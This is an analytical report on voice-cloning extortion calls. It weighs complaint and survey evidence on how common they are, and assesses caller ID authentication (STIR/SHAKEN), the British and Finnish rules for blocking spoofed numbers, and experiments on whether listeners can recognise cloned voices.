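Kathie Gross was just as sure that she had heard her daughter Jordan, and her call came before voice cloning was cheap. She describes the call in AARP's 2020 podcast *Scammers Use Fear in Virtual Extortion Scams*. The girl on the phone said "Mom?", waited for an answer, and said that someone had taken her and put her in a windowless van. Gross called her Jordan. She doubted the story when a man came on next and said "We have him". She later thought she had been easier to fool because Jordan was having trouble at school, so an upset call from her wasn't surprising.

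A victim can stay convinced even after hearing from the real person. An Arizona mother told Penley of Fox News that she had been so sure of the voice with the supposed kidnappers that, when her daughter came on another line, she didn't at first believe it was her. The voice with the kidnappers may have been a clone, but someone who at that moment doubted her real daughter's voice can't reliably say whether the other one was synthetic.

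There is also a selection problem, because the people who report these calls as convincing are the ones who were convinced. Suppose prisoners play the same generic scream to 10,000 people and 100 believe it, which is roughly the success rate the FBI's Erik Arbuthnot estimated for such calls. Another ring calls 100 families with good clones, and 50 believe them. The clones are fifty times as convincing as the scream. All 150 victims will say they recognised the voice, but the 100 who heard the scream will be wrong. These numbers are invented, apart from Arbuthnot's rate, but the problem is general. Victims' certainty can't identify cloned calls unless we already know roughly how common such calls are.

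### The claim that one in four people has met a cloned voice

Surveys are a possible alternative to complaint data, but one frequently repeated result appears in different forms. ZapScam's *AI Voice Cloning Scams* reports that one in four people in a global survey had experienced such a scam. The vendor ScamVerify says that one in four Americans have received a deepfake call, citing a 2025 survey by McAfee, which sells security software. These claims cover different populations and count different things. Someone who hears a robocall with a synthetic voice has arguably received a deepfake call, even though nobody has cloned a relative's voice. The result also depends on whether the question lets people answer yes on behalf of a friend, since one widely discussed case could then produce many positive answers.

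Whatever the question was, respondents could only report what they thought they had heard. Their report of a ten-second call is even weaker evidence than Del Mastro's.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with the recorded losses. A quarter of American adults is about 65 million people. If one in a hundred of them had paid $5,400, they would have lost $3.5 billion, as much as the FTC recorded for all impostor scams in 2025. Most losses go unreported, however. The FTC (2025) cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. But even at that reporting rate, $3.5 billion spread over three years would produce about $56 million a year in reported losses, eleven times what victims of distress scams reported. The claim could still be true if nearly all the calls fail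 or the payments are small. "One in four" would then measure how many people get such calls, but be a poor guide to how many are harmed.

### Overstated or under-counted

The threat may be overstated, because the recorded losses are tiny, they may include ordinary distress calls, and the best-known recent example has no forensic evidence behind it. But scams are under-reported, so actual losses could be much higher. The Consumer Federation of America's *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing* (2026) puts the true cost of scams at 7 to 25 times the reported sum. Applying that multiplier to distress scams gives $35 million to $125 million a year. The multiplier is very uncertain. The FTC's estimate of what fraud cost older Americans in 2024 ranges from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion.

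Under-reporting affects every kind of fraud, however, so voice cloning's true share is larger than its recorded share only if its victims report less often than others. They might, because a fake kidnapping can be traumatic as well as embarrassing, as a journalist pointed out on AARP's podcast. When Gross went to the police, they told her to be glad she hadn't sent money. Someone who took a phone call and paid in cash at a supermarket may also not think to report it to an internet crime centre.

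Still, even if every other category were fully reported, the true total for distress scams would have to be about 42 times the recorded one to reach 1% of the losses reported to the FBI. So the view that the threat is overstated fits the losses better, at least for the United States in 2025. It's much weaker as a claim about the number of calls, since cloned-voice calls that fail to get any money barely appear in these figures. It's also no guide to what happens if rings that now use their own voices start cloning routinely.

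Recordings would be the most useful evidence of how often extortionists use cloned voices. If phone companies or volunteers kept recordings of a random sample of distress calls, analysts could compare the voices with those of the real relatives and estimate the share that were cloned, allowing for detection errors. Police could check seized computers for cloning software and for audio of victims' families. Complaint forms could include questions about what the voice said, whether it answered questions, and whether the caller knew the relative's name before the victim gave it. Knowing this last detail would help distinguish prepared clones from generic screams.

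## Caller ID authentication by phone companies

Extortionists who clone a daughter's voice can also spoof her phone number. Her mother's phone then matches the number to its contact list and shows the daughter's name, perhaps with her photo. STIR/SHAKEN is the North American system meant to expose such spoofing. The company that puts a call onto the network digitally signs the caller's number, and the company that delivers the call checks the signature. The United States has required the system since 2021.

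### How a phone company signs a call

Suppose a woman calls her mother. Her phone company creates a short data record with the number it assigned to her, the number she is calling, the time, and a grade for how much the company knows about her. It signs the record with a private key that only it holds, and attaches the signed record to the message that sets up the call. Any companies in between pass the record along. Her mother's phone company then fetches the matching public key and uses it to check that the first company signed the record and that nobody has altered it. A scammer gains little by copying a signature, because it is tied to one called number and one moment.

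Scammers must also be unable to issue valid signatures. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, decides which companies may sign calls. An approved company receives a token and presents it to one of 11 certification authorities, which issue the certificates used for signing. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telephone regulator, describes this process in its proposed rules, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). Certificates expire, so a company that loses its token eventually loses the ability to sign.

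The grade is called the attestation.

| Grade | What the signing company asserts |
|---|---|
| A | It put the call onto the network, can identify its customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number |
| B | It put the call onto the network and can identify its customer, but hasn't verified the link to the number |
| C | It can't meet the conditions for A or B, for example because it received the call from abroad |

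Only an A amounts to a claim that nobody has spoofed the number. Calls with a B or C may be perfectly genuine.

Suppose a man opens an account, rents a number with the mother's area code, and calls her using a clone of her daughter's voice. His phone company knows who he is and assigned him the number, so it correctly signs the call with an A. The mother's company correctly verifies the signature, and her phone may show a tick beside the number. But neither company has checked whose voice is on the line or why he is calling.

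### Signatures lost along the way

Congress set a deadline of 30 June 2021 for phone companies to authenticate caller ID on the parts of their networks that use internet technology. Companies with 100,000 lines or fewer had until 2022 or 2023, depending on whether they ran their own facilities, and older networks remain exempt, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025).

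That last exemption has done the most damage, because older networks can't carry the signature. A call that crosses one anywhere on its route loses its signature, even if the companies at both ends have complied fully. Eight of the filings in the FCC's 2025 review of the system raised this problem, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*.

As a result, calls between large carriers are signed far more often than calls between small ones. TNS (2026), which sells call-analysis services to phone companies, found that 85% of the traffic between seven large US carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller carriers. It attributes the gap to small carriers' slower replacement of old equipment. The share for large carriers has stopped rising. Telecompetitor's *Top-Tier Carriers Strengthening Robocall Mitigation With Signed Traffic Success* gives 86% for the previous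 edition of the TNS report.

TransNexus, which sells authentication software, measures the share of calls that still have a signature when they arrive, which is closer to what an ordinary customer receives. That share fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025. It had recovered to 48.8% by June 2026, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2026* (2026). The data come from hundreds of phone companies that use TransNexus products, and these companies may not be typical. About half of the calls reaching them were still unsigned five years after the deadline.

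Some of the signature loss may be deliberate. TransNexus suspects, in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, that some providers sign their calls and then route them over old networks to "launder their identity". Such a provider can claim to have followed the rules, though nobody further along the route can identify it. The trade association ACA International and others told the FCC that scammers use such routes to avoid call blocking. The loss may also be innocent, because phone companies often choose the cheapest route available. In 2026, the FCC was still asking how much traffic loses its signature that way.

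A missing signature is too common to be suspicious. If a scammer spoofs a daughter's number to call her mother and the call arrives unsigned, the mother's phone company can't distinguish it from a real call that crossed an old network. A missing signature is stronger evidence of spoofing when both women use large carriers. But about 15% of calls between large carriers were still unsigned in 2025, so blocking them all would have stopped many legitimate calls.

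### A grades on false numbers

The best-known misuse of an A grade involved a voice clone. Two days before New Hampshire's 2024 Democratic presidential primary, Steve Kramer sent voters a recorded message that imitated President Biden's voice and encouraged them not to vote. The calls displayed the number of a local political operative who had no connection to Kramer, according to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025). Lingo Telecom gave 3,978 of the calls a valid signature with an A grade because it relied on its customer's general assurance about the numbers it would use, instead of checking the number on the calls.

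It is harder to tell how common such mistakes are. According to one filing quoted by the FCC, the ten companies generating the most robocalls, or automatically dialled calls, signed 89.4% of their calls with an A. TransNexus put the figure at 97.4% in June 2026 for the ten signers with the highest proportion of robocalls. An A is therefore not evidence that a caller is trustworthy, but these grades weren't necessarily wrong, because a robocaller who rents his numbers and gives his real name qualifies for an A.

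Better evidence comes from numbers that nobody can have the right to use, such as those that don't exist, because an A on a call from one must be wrong. TNS told the FCC that in the first half of 2025 some large carriers gave an A to around 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, and smaller carriers to 57%. The American Bankers Association and other groups reported on 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of the calls had an A or a B. The Bs may have been correct, because a carrier that gives a B makes no claim about the number. The published figure combines the two grades, so it doesn't show how many calls had a false A.

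Calls with lower grades are still more likely to be robocalls. In TransNexus's June 2026 data, robocalls made up 1.9% of calls with an A, 6.4% of those with a B and 8.4% of those with a C. But A calls are much more common. Out of every 1,000 calls that arrived, about 308 had an A, 44 a B and 78 a C. These counts add up to somewhat less than the total for signed calls, so the results are approximate. That works out to about six robocalls with an A and nine with a B or C. Blocking every B and C call would stop roughly 60% of the signed robocalls, but over 90% of the blocked calls would not be robocalls.

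All of these figures also concern robocalls. Someone who calls one family pretending to be a lawyer doesn't look like a robocaller, so the grades may be even less useful for finding him.

### Robocalls, complaints and losses

The FCC counts consumer complaints by the kind of violation they allege.

| Year | Spoofed caller ID | Robocalls and junk faxes | Sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list |
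|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 53,763 | 38,657 | 92,043 |
| 2021 | 57,075 | 46,189 | 97,677 |
| 2022 | 39,744 | 39,436 | 70,753 |
| 2023 | 31,594 | 31,042 | 57,917 |
| 2024 | 29,180 | 33,137 | 73,028 |

Complaints about spoofing fell 49% between 2021 and 2024, while the other two kinds fell 28% and 25%. In 2024 the other two rose again, but spoofing complaints continued to fall. We would expect this if authentication had led some callers to switch from false numbers to real ones. It is the most encouraging evidence for the system in these figures, but it is weak, because one complaint can count in several categories and people who complain about spoofing usually can't see where a call really came from.

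Complaints also cover a tiny share of calls. Telecompetitor's *FCC Takes Aim at Third Parties in the STIR/SHAKEN Caller ID Framework* puts US robocalls at almost 4.9 billion in one October, probably October 2024. At that rate, the FCC received one spoofing complaint for every two million robocalls. Many robocalls, such as pharmacy reminders, are lawful, so the total doesn't measure fraud either.

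Losses remained high while spoofing complaints fell. Americans told the FTC they had lost $948 million to fraud by phone call in 2024, with a median loss of $1,500. In a survey by Hiya, a company that sells call protection, 15% of respondents said they had lost money to a phone scam in the past year, and the average US loss was $682. If those figures held for all 260 million American adults, the total would be about $27 billion, or 28 times the amount reported to the FTC. No one can tell from estimates this far apart whether authentication prevented a substantial amount of fraud or none.

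The official reviews didn't set out to answer that question. The FCC must assess the system every three years. In its first report, in 2022, it considered only whether the technology could authenticate caller ID, according to Mondaq's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025). For the second, in 2025, it asked whether it should also consider the effect on spoofed calls or illegal robocalls. Even these broader tests don't include money lost. In the second report, the FCC acknowledged the problem of improper grades, and it drew on that report for its May 2026 proposals. In the cost-benefit section of those proposals, the FCC cites no study linking authentication to lower losses and asks the public what data it could use to measure the benefits.

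Phone companies had different deadlines for checking caller ID signatures, so researchers could have tested whether the checks reduced losses to impersonation scams. They could have compared losses among customers whose companies began checking in 2021 with those among customers whose companies started later or still use old networks. They would have had to adjust for age, since people who keep an old landline are probably older and may be more exposed to these scams anyway.

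### How much a false number helps the caller

Authentication can prevent losses only where a false number helps deceive the victim. Tu and colleagues' experiment with university staff provides some of the little direct evidence on this. The fake tax call apparently tricked 2 people in 300 without a local area code and 6 in 300 with one. If the area code made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. Posing as the university's payroll office instead of the tax agency made a clearer difference. The researchers also varied the name on the display, and concluded overall that spoofed caller ID had a significant effect on whether people gave up the number the caller asked for.

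Authentication wouldn't remove all of that effect, because anyone can rent a number with a local area code and receive a legitimate A grade. A signature check could stop a caller from displaying the payroll office's own number if the companies involved graded the call honestly and acted on the result.

The experiment also didn't test the case that matters most for voice cloning, a call that seems to come from a number in the victim's contacts. A daughter's name on the screen looks like identification, while a local area code is only a slight hint that the caller is nearby, so a familiar name could have a much larger effect than anything Tu and colleagues measured.

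In the past, callers who posed as relatives made up reasons for the unfamiliar number. In Japan, the "son" said he had lost his phone, and in America, the "grandson" said he was calling from jail. Many people believed these stories, so authentication would have done little to stop the older scams. Cloning could make spoofing more attractive, however. A ring that has researched a family well enough to copy the daughter's voice may also have her number. If the ring spoofed it, her name on the screen and her voice on the line would each make the other more believable.

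### Tracing calls and feeding blocking software

Defenders of STIR/SHAKEN don't expect it to stop fraud by itself. *Comments of the Voice on the Net Coalition* (2025), from a group of internet phone companies, calls it an important tool among many. One benefit is that it makes calls easier to trace.

Without a signature, investigators have to trace a call back from the victim's phone company, asking each company in turn which one handed it the call, until they reach the source. A signature identifies the company that signed the call. ZipDX, a conference-call company that campaigns against robocalls, found that the originating company had signed the call in roughly 65% of traces. It also found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed. If that concentration is typical, regulators could stop many illegal calls by acting against a few companies.

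The FCC requires phone companies to answer tracing requests within 24 hours. In November 2026 it cut eight companies off from US networks for failing to answer several requests, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). The penalty is serious because a company that can't connect to other networks can't deliver its customers' calls.

But tracing only helps if somebody acts on the result. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC about SK Teleco, a provider that traces repeatedly identified as a source of scam calls. The companies that carried SK Teleco's traffic knew this and kept accepting it. Punishing the caller can also be hard, as Kramer's case shows. The FCC identified him and fined him $6 million in September 2024, then had to refer the unpaid fine to the Justice Department. Neither agency collected any penalties that year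 under the law covering robocalls and spoofing.

When a family has just paid a ransom, tracing the call is too late to save the money unless it helps police find the person collecting the payment. A trace leads first to a phone company, which may have only a false name for its customer. According to the American Bankers Association's consultant, most illegal calls now start inside the United States, through phone companies that the callers have set up there. Once the victim answers, a second internet call connects them to a scammer overseas. Investigators who traced the first call would reach the American company and would need its records to go further.

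Signatures also provide data for the software that phone companies use to label calls as spam or block them. The software combines the grade with other clues, such as how many calls a number makes and how long they last. Reliable signatures also help it judge a company's record, since a company whose signed calls are often fraudulent can't easily blame another. A false A grade can make a bad call look safe. TNS's *Mind the STIR/SHAKEN Gap* (2023) reports that the seven large carriers' share of unwanted robocalls fell from 8% to 2% in a year, and attributes the drop to STIR/SHAKEN. This is some evidence that signing has changed where unwanted robocalls come from, but the shares don't show whether the total number fell. Callers may simply have moved to smaller carriers.

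### The proposals of May 2026

The FCC's proposals address most of the weaknesses above. Companies could not choose an old network when they could use one that preserves signatures. Most companies would have to block calls that reach them unsigned over an internet connection, except emergency calls. A company could no longer do as Lingo did and give an A because a customer has made a general promise. A reseller that deals directly with the caller would have to decide the grade itself, since the larger company that signs for it may not know who the caller is. Improper grades would carry a base fine of $1,000 per call.

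Companies would also have to investigate any provider whose calls they accept. They would collect its ownership records and bank details, speak to one of its managers, and monitor its traffic. This could make it more expensive for a ring to set up its own phone company. It would do less to stop a ring that opens an ordinary account with a respectable company, though the FCC is separately considering stricter identity checks on customers.

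The rules would take effect at least a year after their official publication, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Meanwhile, in December 2025, the FCC (2025) tightened its conditions for internet phone companies that obtain numbers directly, because robocallers were using them to get around authentication. On 19 November 2026 it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US numbers, according to Phillips (2026) in *Fed up with robocalls?*. Both measures limit who can obtain real numbers, which becomes more important as false ones become harder to use.

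### What authentication can stop when the voice is cloned

Voice cloning doesn't weaken STIR/SHAKEN, because the system doesn't depend on how the caller sounds. If the phone companies involved sign calls honestly, preserve the signature and act on failures, a scammer should no longer be able to display the daughter's number from another phone. That would remove the strongest support a cloned voice could get from the phone itself. This protection is currently most achievable for calls between large American carriers and least achievable for calls that cross old networks.

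Calls from abroad will remain a weak point even if every American company complies. A US company that receives a call from a foreign network normally can't vouch for the caller, so it gives the call a C. A daughter calling from a holiday in Mexico may get the same grade as a scammer there who displays her number. Blocking both would cut off relatives who really are in trouble overseas. Phone companies are working on a way to verify signatures across borders, but it would depend on foreign companies grading their callers honestly.

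The more common distress call works without the daughter's number. The caller posing as her can say she is using a policeman's phone, or a stranger can come on the line and say he has taken her phone. Deborah Del Mastro's caller had a local area code and claimed to be holding her daughter, so an unfamiliar number fitted his story. A ring can rent such a number and correctly receive an A grade. It can also use a SIM box, a device that holds many ordinary mobile SIM cards and makes calls through them, which TNS (2026) lists among the methods undermining trust in the grades. A tick beside the number could help the scammer if the victim takes it to mean that the call is safe.

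Rings can also avoid the system by calling through a messaging app. These calls travel over the internet between copies of the app, so no phone company signs them. If a scammer has taken over the daughter's account, the call will appear under her name and photo, and only the app's operator could detect the takeover.

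## Blocking calls that display false numbers

A phone company can recognise some false numbers without a signature. A British landline is in Britain, so a call that arrives from abroad displaying a British landline number is probably spoofed. Regulators in several countries now expect phone companies to refuse such calls when a foreign network hands them over. This works even if the foreign network doesn't cooperate.

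### Which numbers a company can refuse

The simplest rule is to block calls that display a number on a "do not originate" list, which contains numbers that banks and government offices use only to receive calls, such as the one on the back of a bank card. Britain's telecoms regulator, Ofcom, began sharing such a list with phone companies in 2019. The tax office, HMRC, has since reported fewer impersonation scams using its numbers, according to Ofcom's *Calling Line Identification (CLI) authentication assessment and future roadmap* (2024). A list like this could have stopped the American tax callers from displaying the IRS's own toll-free number. It can't protect relatives' numbers, because relatives also use them to make calls.

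Rules against using domestic landline numbers on calls from abroad cover far more numbers, but Britain's first version didn't apply to the number recipients see. Every call carries one number that phone companies use to identify where it came from and another that appears on the recipient's screen. The two can differ legitimately, as when a call centre displays its client's number. From May 2023 Ofcom expected companies to check only the first number, so scammers could still display a British landline number. After companies and others reported that these calls remained a problem, Ofcom extended the rule to the displayed number from January 2025, with exceptions for some legitimate uses.

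Mobile numbers are harder to check because people take their phones abroad. A call from Spain that displays a British mobile number may come from a scammer or from a daughter on holiday. In a roaming check, the phone company receiving the call asks the number's own network whether that phone is abroad. Oman, Poland and Saudi Arabia use such checks, according to Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026). Finnish phone companies use a shared verification service, according to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Finnish Move Blocks Over 200,000 Scam Calls a Day*. Finland made blocking compulsory for every phone company because scammers could otherwise have sent their calls through any company that didn't take part.

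### Why Britain chose blocking over signing

In 2023 Ofcom considered a signing system similar to STIR/SHAKEN, under which phone companies would by default have refused most unsigned calls with British numbers. Ofcom decided against it in February 2024, mainly because British companies, like American ones, couldn't have vouched for callers from abroad. Signing also couldn't show whether a British mobile was really roaming, so that would have needed a separate check. Ofcom expected the system to be complex, expensive and slow to introduce, and thought blocking could reduce spoofing sooner. Ireland's regulator had also declined to adopt STIR/SHAKEN, because it works only on internet-based networks.

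These are good reasons to start with blocking, but a border check can't catch a false number on a call that starts inside the country. Ofcom acknowledged that some British companies may let their customers spoof numbers, and warned that scammers could bring foreign calls in through connections meant for domestic traffic. A signature would help identify the company responsible. Finland needed signatures less because its phone companies already had to make sure that numbers on domestic calls were genuine. NCSC-FI, the national cyber security centre, said that spoofing was a problem only in calls from abroad.

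The United States is in a different position if most illegal calls now start within the country, as the American Bankers Association's consultant believes. In its draft *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (October 2025), the FCC still proposed marking calls from abroad and asked whether to ban spoofed US numbers on them.

### Calls blocked and money lost

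The table lists blocked calls and losses separately. The Finnish figures come from *Obligations of the Regulation come into effect* (2023), by the telecoms regulator Traficom, and from EUCPN's *Scam call and payment fraud prevention*, an entry for a European crime-prevention award. The British figures come from Ofcom. The Italian figure comes from *Robocalls*, a survey of many countries by Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026).

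| Country and rule | Start | Calls blocked | Change in losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland: domestic landline numbers on calls from abroad | July 2022; the phone company Elisa began blocking in 2021 | over 23 million by Elisa, including later mobile blocking | fake technical support: €7.1 million in 2020–21, under €3,000 in 2022 |
| Finland: mobile numbers not really roaming | October 2023 | over 200,000 on several days in the first two weeks | no separate figure |
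| Britain: domestic landline numbers on calls from abroad | May 2023, extended January 2025 | up to 1 million a day by BT in its first month of blocking | fraud by call or text: about £213 million in 2022, £160 million in 2025 |
| Italy: calls from abroad disguised as Italian | November 2025 | 7.5 million a day on average | no figure |

Finland's fall in losses is the most impressive, at more than 99.9% from the yearly average for 2020 and 2021. Traficom credits the landline rule, which took effect in July 2022, and puts that year's loss at €600, though that figure may cover only the months after the rule began. But if losses for the whole year were under €3,000, they had almost disappeared before the rule took effect.

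Elisa's earlier blocking is a plausible explanation for the fall. In July 2021 about 75% of the international calls it monitored displayed false numbers. Elisa's security chief recalls in TelecomDrive's *Call blocking solution from Elisa reveals phone scammers' playbook* that scammers kept trying for a couple of weeks before they realised their calls weren't getting through. But Elisa has only about 40% of the Finnish market, so its blocking could explain the whole fall only if scammers also gave up on the other companies' customers or those companies started blocking early. Something unrelated, such as the closure of a call centre abroad, could also have contributed. Elisa and Traficom wrote the award entry, and Elisa sells its system to other countries, though the police supplied the figures for crime reports and losses.

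The number of blocked calls is a poor measure of success, because it should fall once scammers give up. GASA reports that Finland's mobile check blocks over 200,000 calls a day and about half a million a month. Both figures can be right only if the daily figure applies to just a few busy days.

Total Finnish losses to digital fraud kept rising after both rules were in force. According to bank data from Finance Finland, the financial industry's association, they rose from about €44 million in 2023 to €62.9 million in 2024. In 2025 they reached €72.5 million. Much of this fraud happens online, so the increase doesn't show that call blocking failed.

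"Safe account" scams are a closer test of whether callers switched scripts. The caller typically poses as a bank employee and persuades the victim to move money out of supposed danger. Finns sent these scammers €38.4 million in 2025, of which banks blocked or recovered €23.8 million, according to Finance Finland. The remaining €14.6 million is about four times what fake technical support had taken per year before blocking. The comparison can't show how much fraud moved from one script to the other, because banks usually record more fraud than the police do and safe-account scams are a new category in the banks' statistics. Even so, the losses show that fake bank calls could still make a lot of money after Finland had largely stopped foreign callers from spoofing its numbers.

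The evidence from Britain's losses is weaker but still encouraging. The table's British figures are for authorised payment fraud, in which the victim makes the payment. Losses to frauds that began with a call or text fell by about a quarter between 2022 and 2025, while losses to authorised payment fraud overall rose by 19%. But these frauds made up almost the same share of cases in both years (18% and 17%), so most of the relative improvement came from smaller losses per case. Blocking calls that displayed banks' numbers could have caused this by preventing some of the most expensive frauds, but so could better checks by the banks.

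Surveys suggest that suspicious calls have become less common in Britain. In September 2021, 39% of adults had received one on a landline in the previous three months (Ofcom, 2021), or about 56% of those with a landline, since 30% had none. By February 2026, the share of landline users had fallen to 39%. The share of mobile users fell from about 45% to 32%. The two surveys used different questions, and neither measured how many of the calls displayed false numbers.

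A count of calls blocked under the landline rule would help, but Ofcom declined to release one when someone requested it in June 2026. Its reply, *Freedom of Information request* (2026), said that Ofcom intended to publish the information. A week later, in its decision on mobile numbers, Ofcom estimated that major phone companies block about 1% of all calls entering their networks as suspected scam or nuisance calls.

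### Britain's new rule for mobile numbers

Ofcom's landline rule exempted mobile numbers to avoid blocking calls from travellers. On 15 July 2026, Ofcom decided to cover mobile numbers too, though without a roaming check like Finland's. From 15 July 2027, if a call from abroad displays a British mobile number that nobody has verified, the first British company to receive the call should mark the number as withheld. The call will still go through, but the recipient won't see a number.

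Travellers on 4G or 5G should mostly be unaffected, because their calls normally pass through their own British network, which can check the number. Calls made over older 2G and 3G networks may bypass the home network. Ofcom originally planned to route more of these calls through it so that genuine callers' numbers could be shown again, but dropped the plan because the costs seemed too high for a shrinking number of calls.

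Ofcom also rejected roaming checks by the companies that bring calls into Britain. British customers can keep their numbers when they change networks, so one check might need several queries and delay the call. A central database would avoid some of this, but it would list every British customer abroad and would need careful protection. Blocking the calls outright risked cutting off genuine travellers. The consumer group Which? disputed that blocking would be too onerous, and pointed out that Ofcom hadn't estimated its cost.

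The rule probably has many spoofed calls to catch. Of the calls from abroad that displayed British mobile numbers, British mobile networks knew only about one in six to be genuine. For individual companies, the share ranged from one in four to one in thirteen. Some of the rest come from legitimate internet phone services, but Ofcom thinks criminals make tens or even hundreds of millions of calls a year with spoofed British mobile numbers.

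Withholding the number should reduce how often people answer. In Ofcom's survey, 24% said they were likely to answer an unfamiliar British mobile number, compared with 17% for a withheld one. If people behave as they said, scammers would lose about 30% of their answered calls. Only 8% said they were likely to answer a number with an unfamiliar foreign country code, so labelling the calls as foreign might discourage more people than withholding the number, which hides that they came from abroad. Ofcom says that differences between phones and signalling systems make it hard to require a warning such as "suspicious call".

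### How callers get around blocking

Some scammers spoof a type of number that the rules don't cover. British phone companies told Ofcom that callers may have moved from false landline numbers to false mobile numbers once landline blocking began. In Finland, scammers can use foreign numbers beginning with +29, which resemble the 0295 numbers of Finnish authorities. The phone company Elisa has also seen scammers call the same person from several foreign numbers in quick succession. Traficom reported that in autumn 2025 callers posed as specialists from Finland's cyber security centre.

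A scammer abroad can also use a real domestic number, either by renting one from an internet phone service or by having an accomplice set up racks of SIM boxes, known as a SIM farm. Border checks don't catch these calls because the numbers are genuine. Altwlkany and colleagues report that police in South Africa seized more than 1,000 SIM cards in one operation against cybercrime, which suggests how many a fraud group can collect. Britain's new rules also require companies to set volume limits on pay-as-you-go SIM cards, according to MLex's *Mobile phone providers face new UK rules for cracking down on scammers* (2026). Traficom says the authorities have much better ways to intervene against a Finnish phone subscription than against a call from abroad.

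Messaging apps let callers leave the phone network. In Japan, about 80% of fraud calls in the first half of 2025 came from abroad, up from 70% in 2024. Callers typically start with an international phone call and then move the victim to a video chat on the messaging app Line. Blocking false domestic numbers wouldn't stop the phone call if it displayed its real foreign number, and phone companies can't block the video chat.

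### When the call imitates a relative's number

A fraud ring abroad might clone a Finnish woman's voice and spoof her mobile number to call her parents. The roaming check should block the call while she is at home, but if it only tests whether her phone is abroad, it could let the call through while she is travelling, when her parents would find a call for help most believable. Routing calls through her own network is safer because that network can check the call itself as well as her location.

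In Britain, Ofcom's guidance doesn't yet expect phone companies to stop a scammer from calling parents under their daughter's number. From July 2027, the parents should see a withheld number instead of her name, so the display would no longer falsely confirm that she is calling, but it wouldn't reveal who is. They couldn't safely ignore the call, because a real call from their daughter over an old foreign network could also show a withheld number.

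Like authentication, these rules don't help if the cloned voice claims to be calling from a stranger's phone and the ring uses a real domestic SIM card. Mass callers need many such cards, because companies cut off numbers that make too many suspicious calls. A ring that has researched a few families might need only one or two cards, which would cost far less than the $5,400 that Deborah Del Mastro lost, and it might never make enough calls to be cut off. Blocking is therefore likely to hinder mass-dialled fraud more than targeted voice-cloning extortion.

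Ofcom expects some genuine travellers to switch to messaging apps, which its rule doesn't cover, if their numbers appear as withheld. Families may then get more used to receiving real calls for help on these apps, where phone companies can't check who is calling.

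## Whether people and software can recognise a cloned voice

A mother who hears a clone of her daughter's voice could detect the fraud by noticing either that the speech is synthetic or that the speaker isn't her daughter. These are separate abilities, because a clone may sound artificial but very like the daughter, or human but like somebody else. Most experiments don't reproduce the phone line or the fear she would probably feel on a real call.

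### Telling synthetic speech from human speech

Some of the worst results come from a small experiment. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 Americans 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, each the opening of a scam call about a bank account, tax, a lottery or a prize. Two men had recorded half the clips, and a commercial speech generator had produced the rest from the same scripts. Listeners identified 37.5% correctly. Their sensitivity, a measure of how well they could tell the two kinds of voice apart regardless of any preference for one answer, was close to zero.

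The researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so that score doesn't necessarily mean listeners did worse than guessing. Someone who chose "unsure" for a quarter of the clips and guessed the rest would also average 37.5%. The result may also depend on the particular voices, since the experiment used only two human and two synthetic ones. The synthetic ones were stock voices that imitated nobody the listeners knew, so the experiment is more relevant to a fake bank official than to a fake daughter.

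People did better in larger studies. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs software and asked 300 listeners to judge whether clips, played one at a time, were real. The listeners were right about 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged speech from 138 synthesis systems. Players were right about 71.2% of the fakes overall, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which a fraudster can easily buy.

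In both studies, listeners mistook about a third of the real voices for fakes. At that rate, a mother who hung up whenever a voice sounded artificial would hang up on about a third of her daughter's real calls.

People may be getting worse at recognising real voices. In a similar game in 2021, players correctly identified 72.7% of real clips, compared with 64.1% in 2026, while scores on fakes barely changed. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of genuine speech. But some of the real clips in the later game came from newer collections, so the change in recordings could explain part of the drop.

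### Telling a clone from the person it copies

For voice-cloning extortion, it matters more whether the clone passes for a particular person. Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to another 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning that some voices might be synthetic. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners the same question about 100 public figures, whom the listeners usually couldn't name. The table gives the median listener's rate for the earlier study and the average rate for the later one.

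| Pair of clips | "Same person", Barrington and colleagues | "Same person", Tang and Groh |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

The rates differ a lot between the two studies, but in both, the rate for clones was roughly four-fifths of the way from the rate for strangers to the rate for the real person. Tang and Groh's listeners also said that two real recordings of the same person were of different people in 31% of pairs, probably because a person's voice varies between recordings.

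A mother knows her daughter's voice far better than these listeners knew the speakers, and some evidence suggests that familiarity helps. Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025) found that the brain seems to represent personally familiar voices in finer detail than unfamiliar ones. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* describes an experiment with cloned voices of participants and their friends. People who knew a voice rated its clone as less trustworthy than the recording, or about the same, while strangers tended to prefer the clone. Friends may therefore notice something wrong, but the researchers asked for impressions of the voice, not whether it was real.

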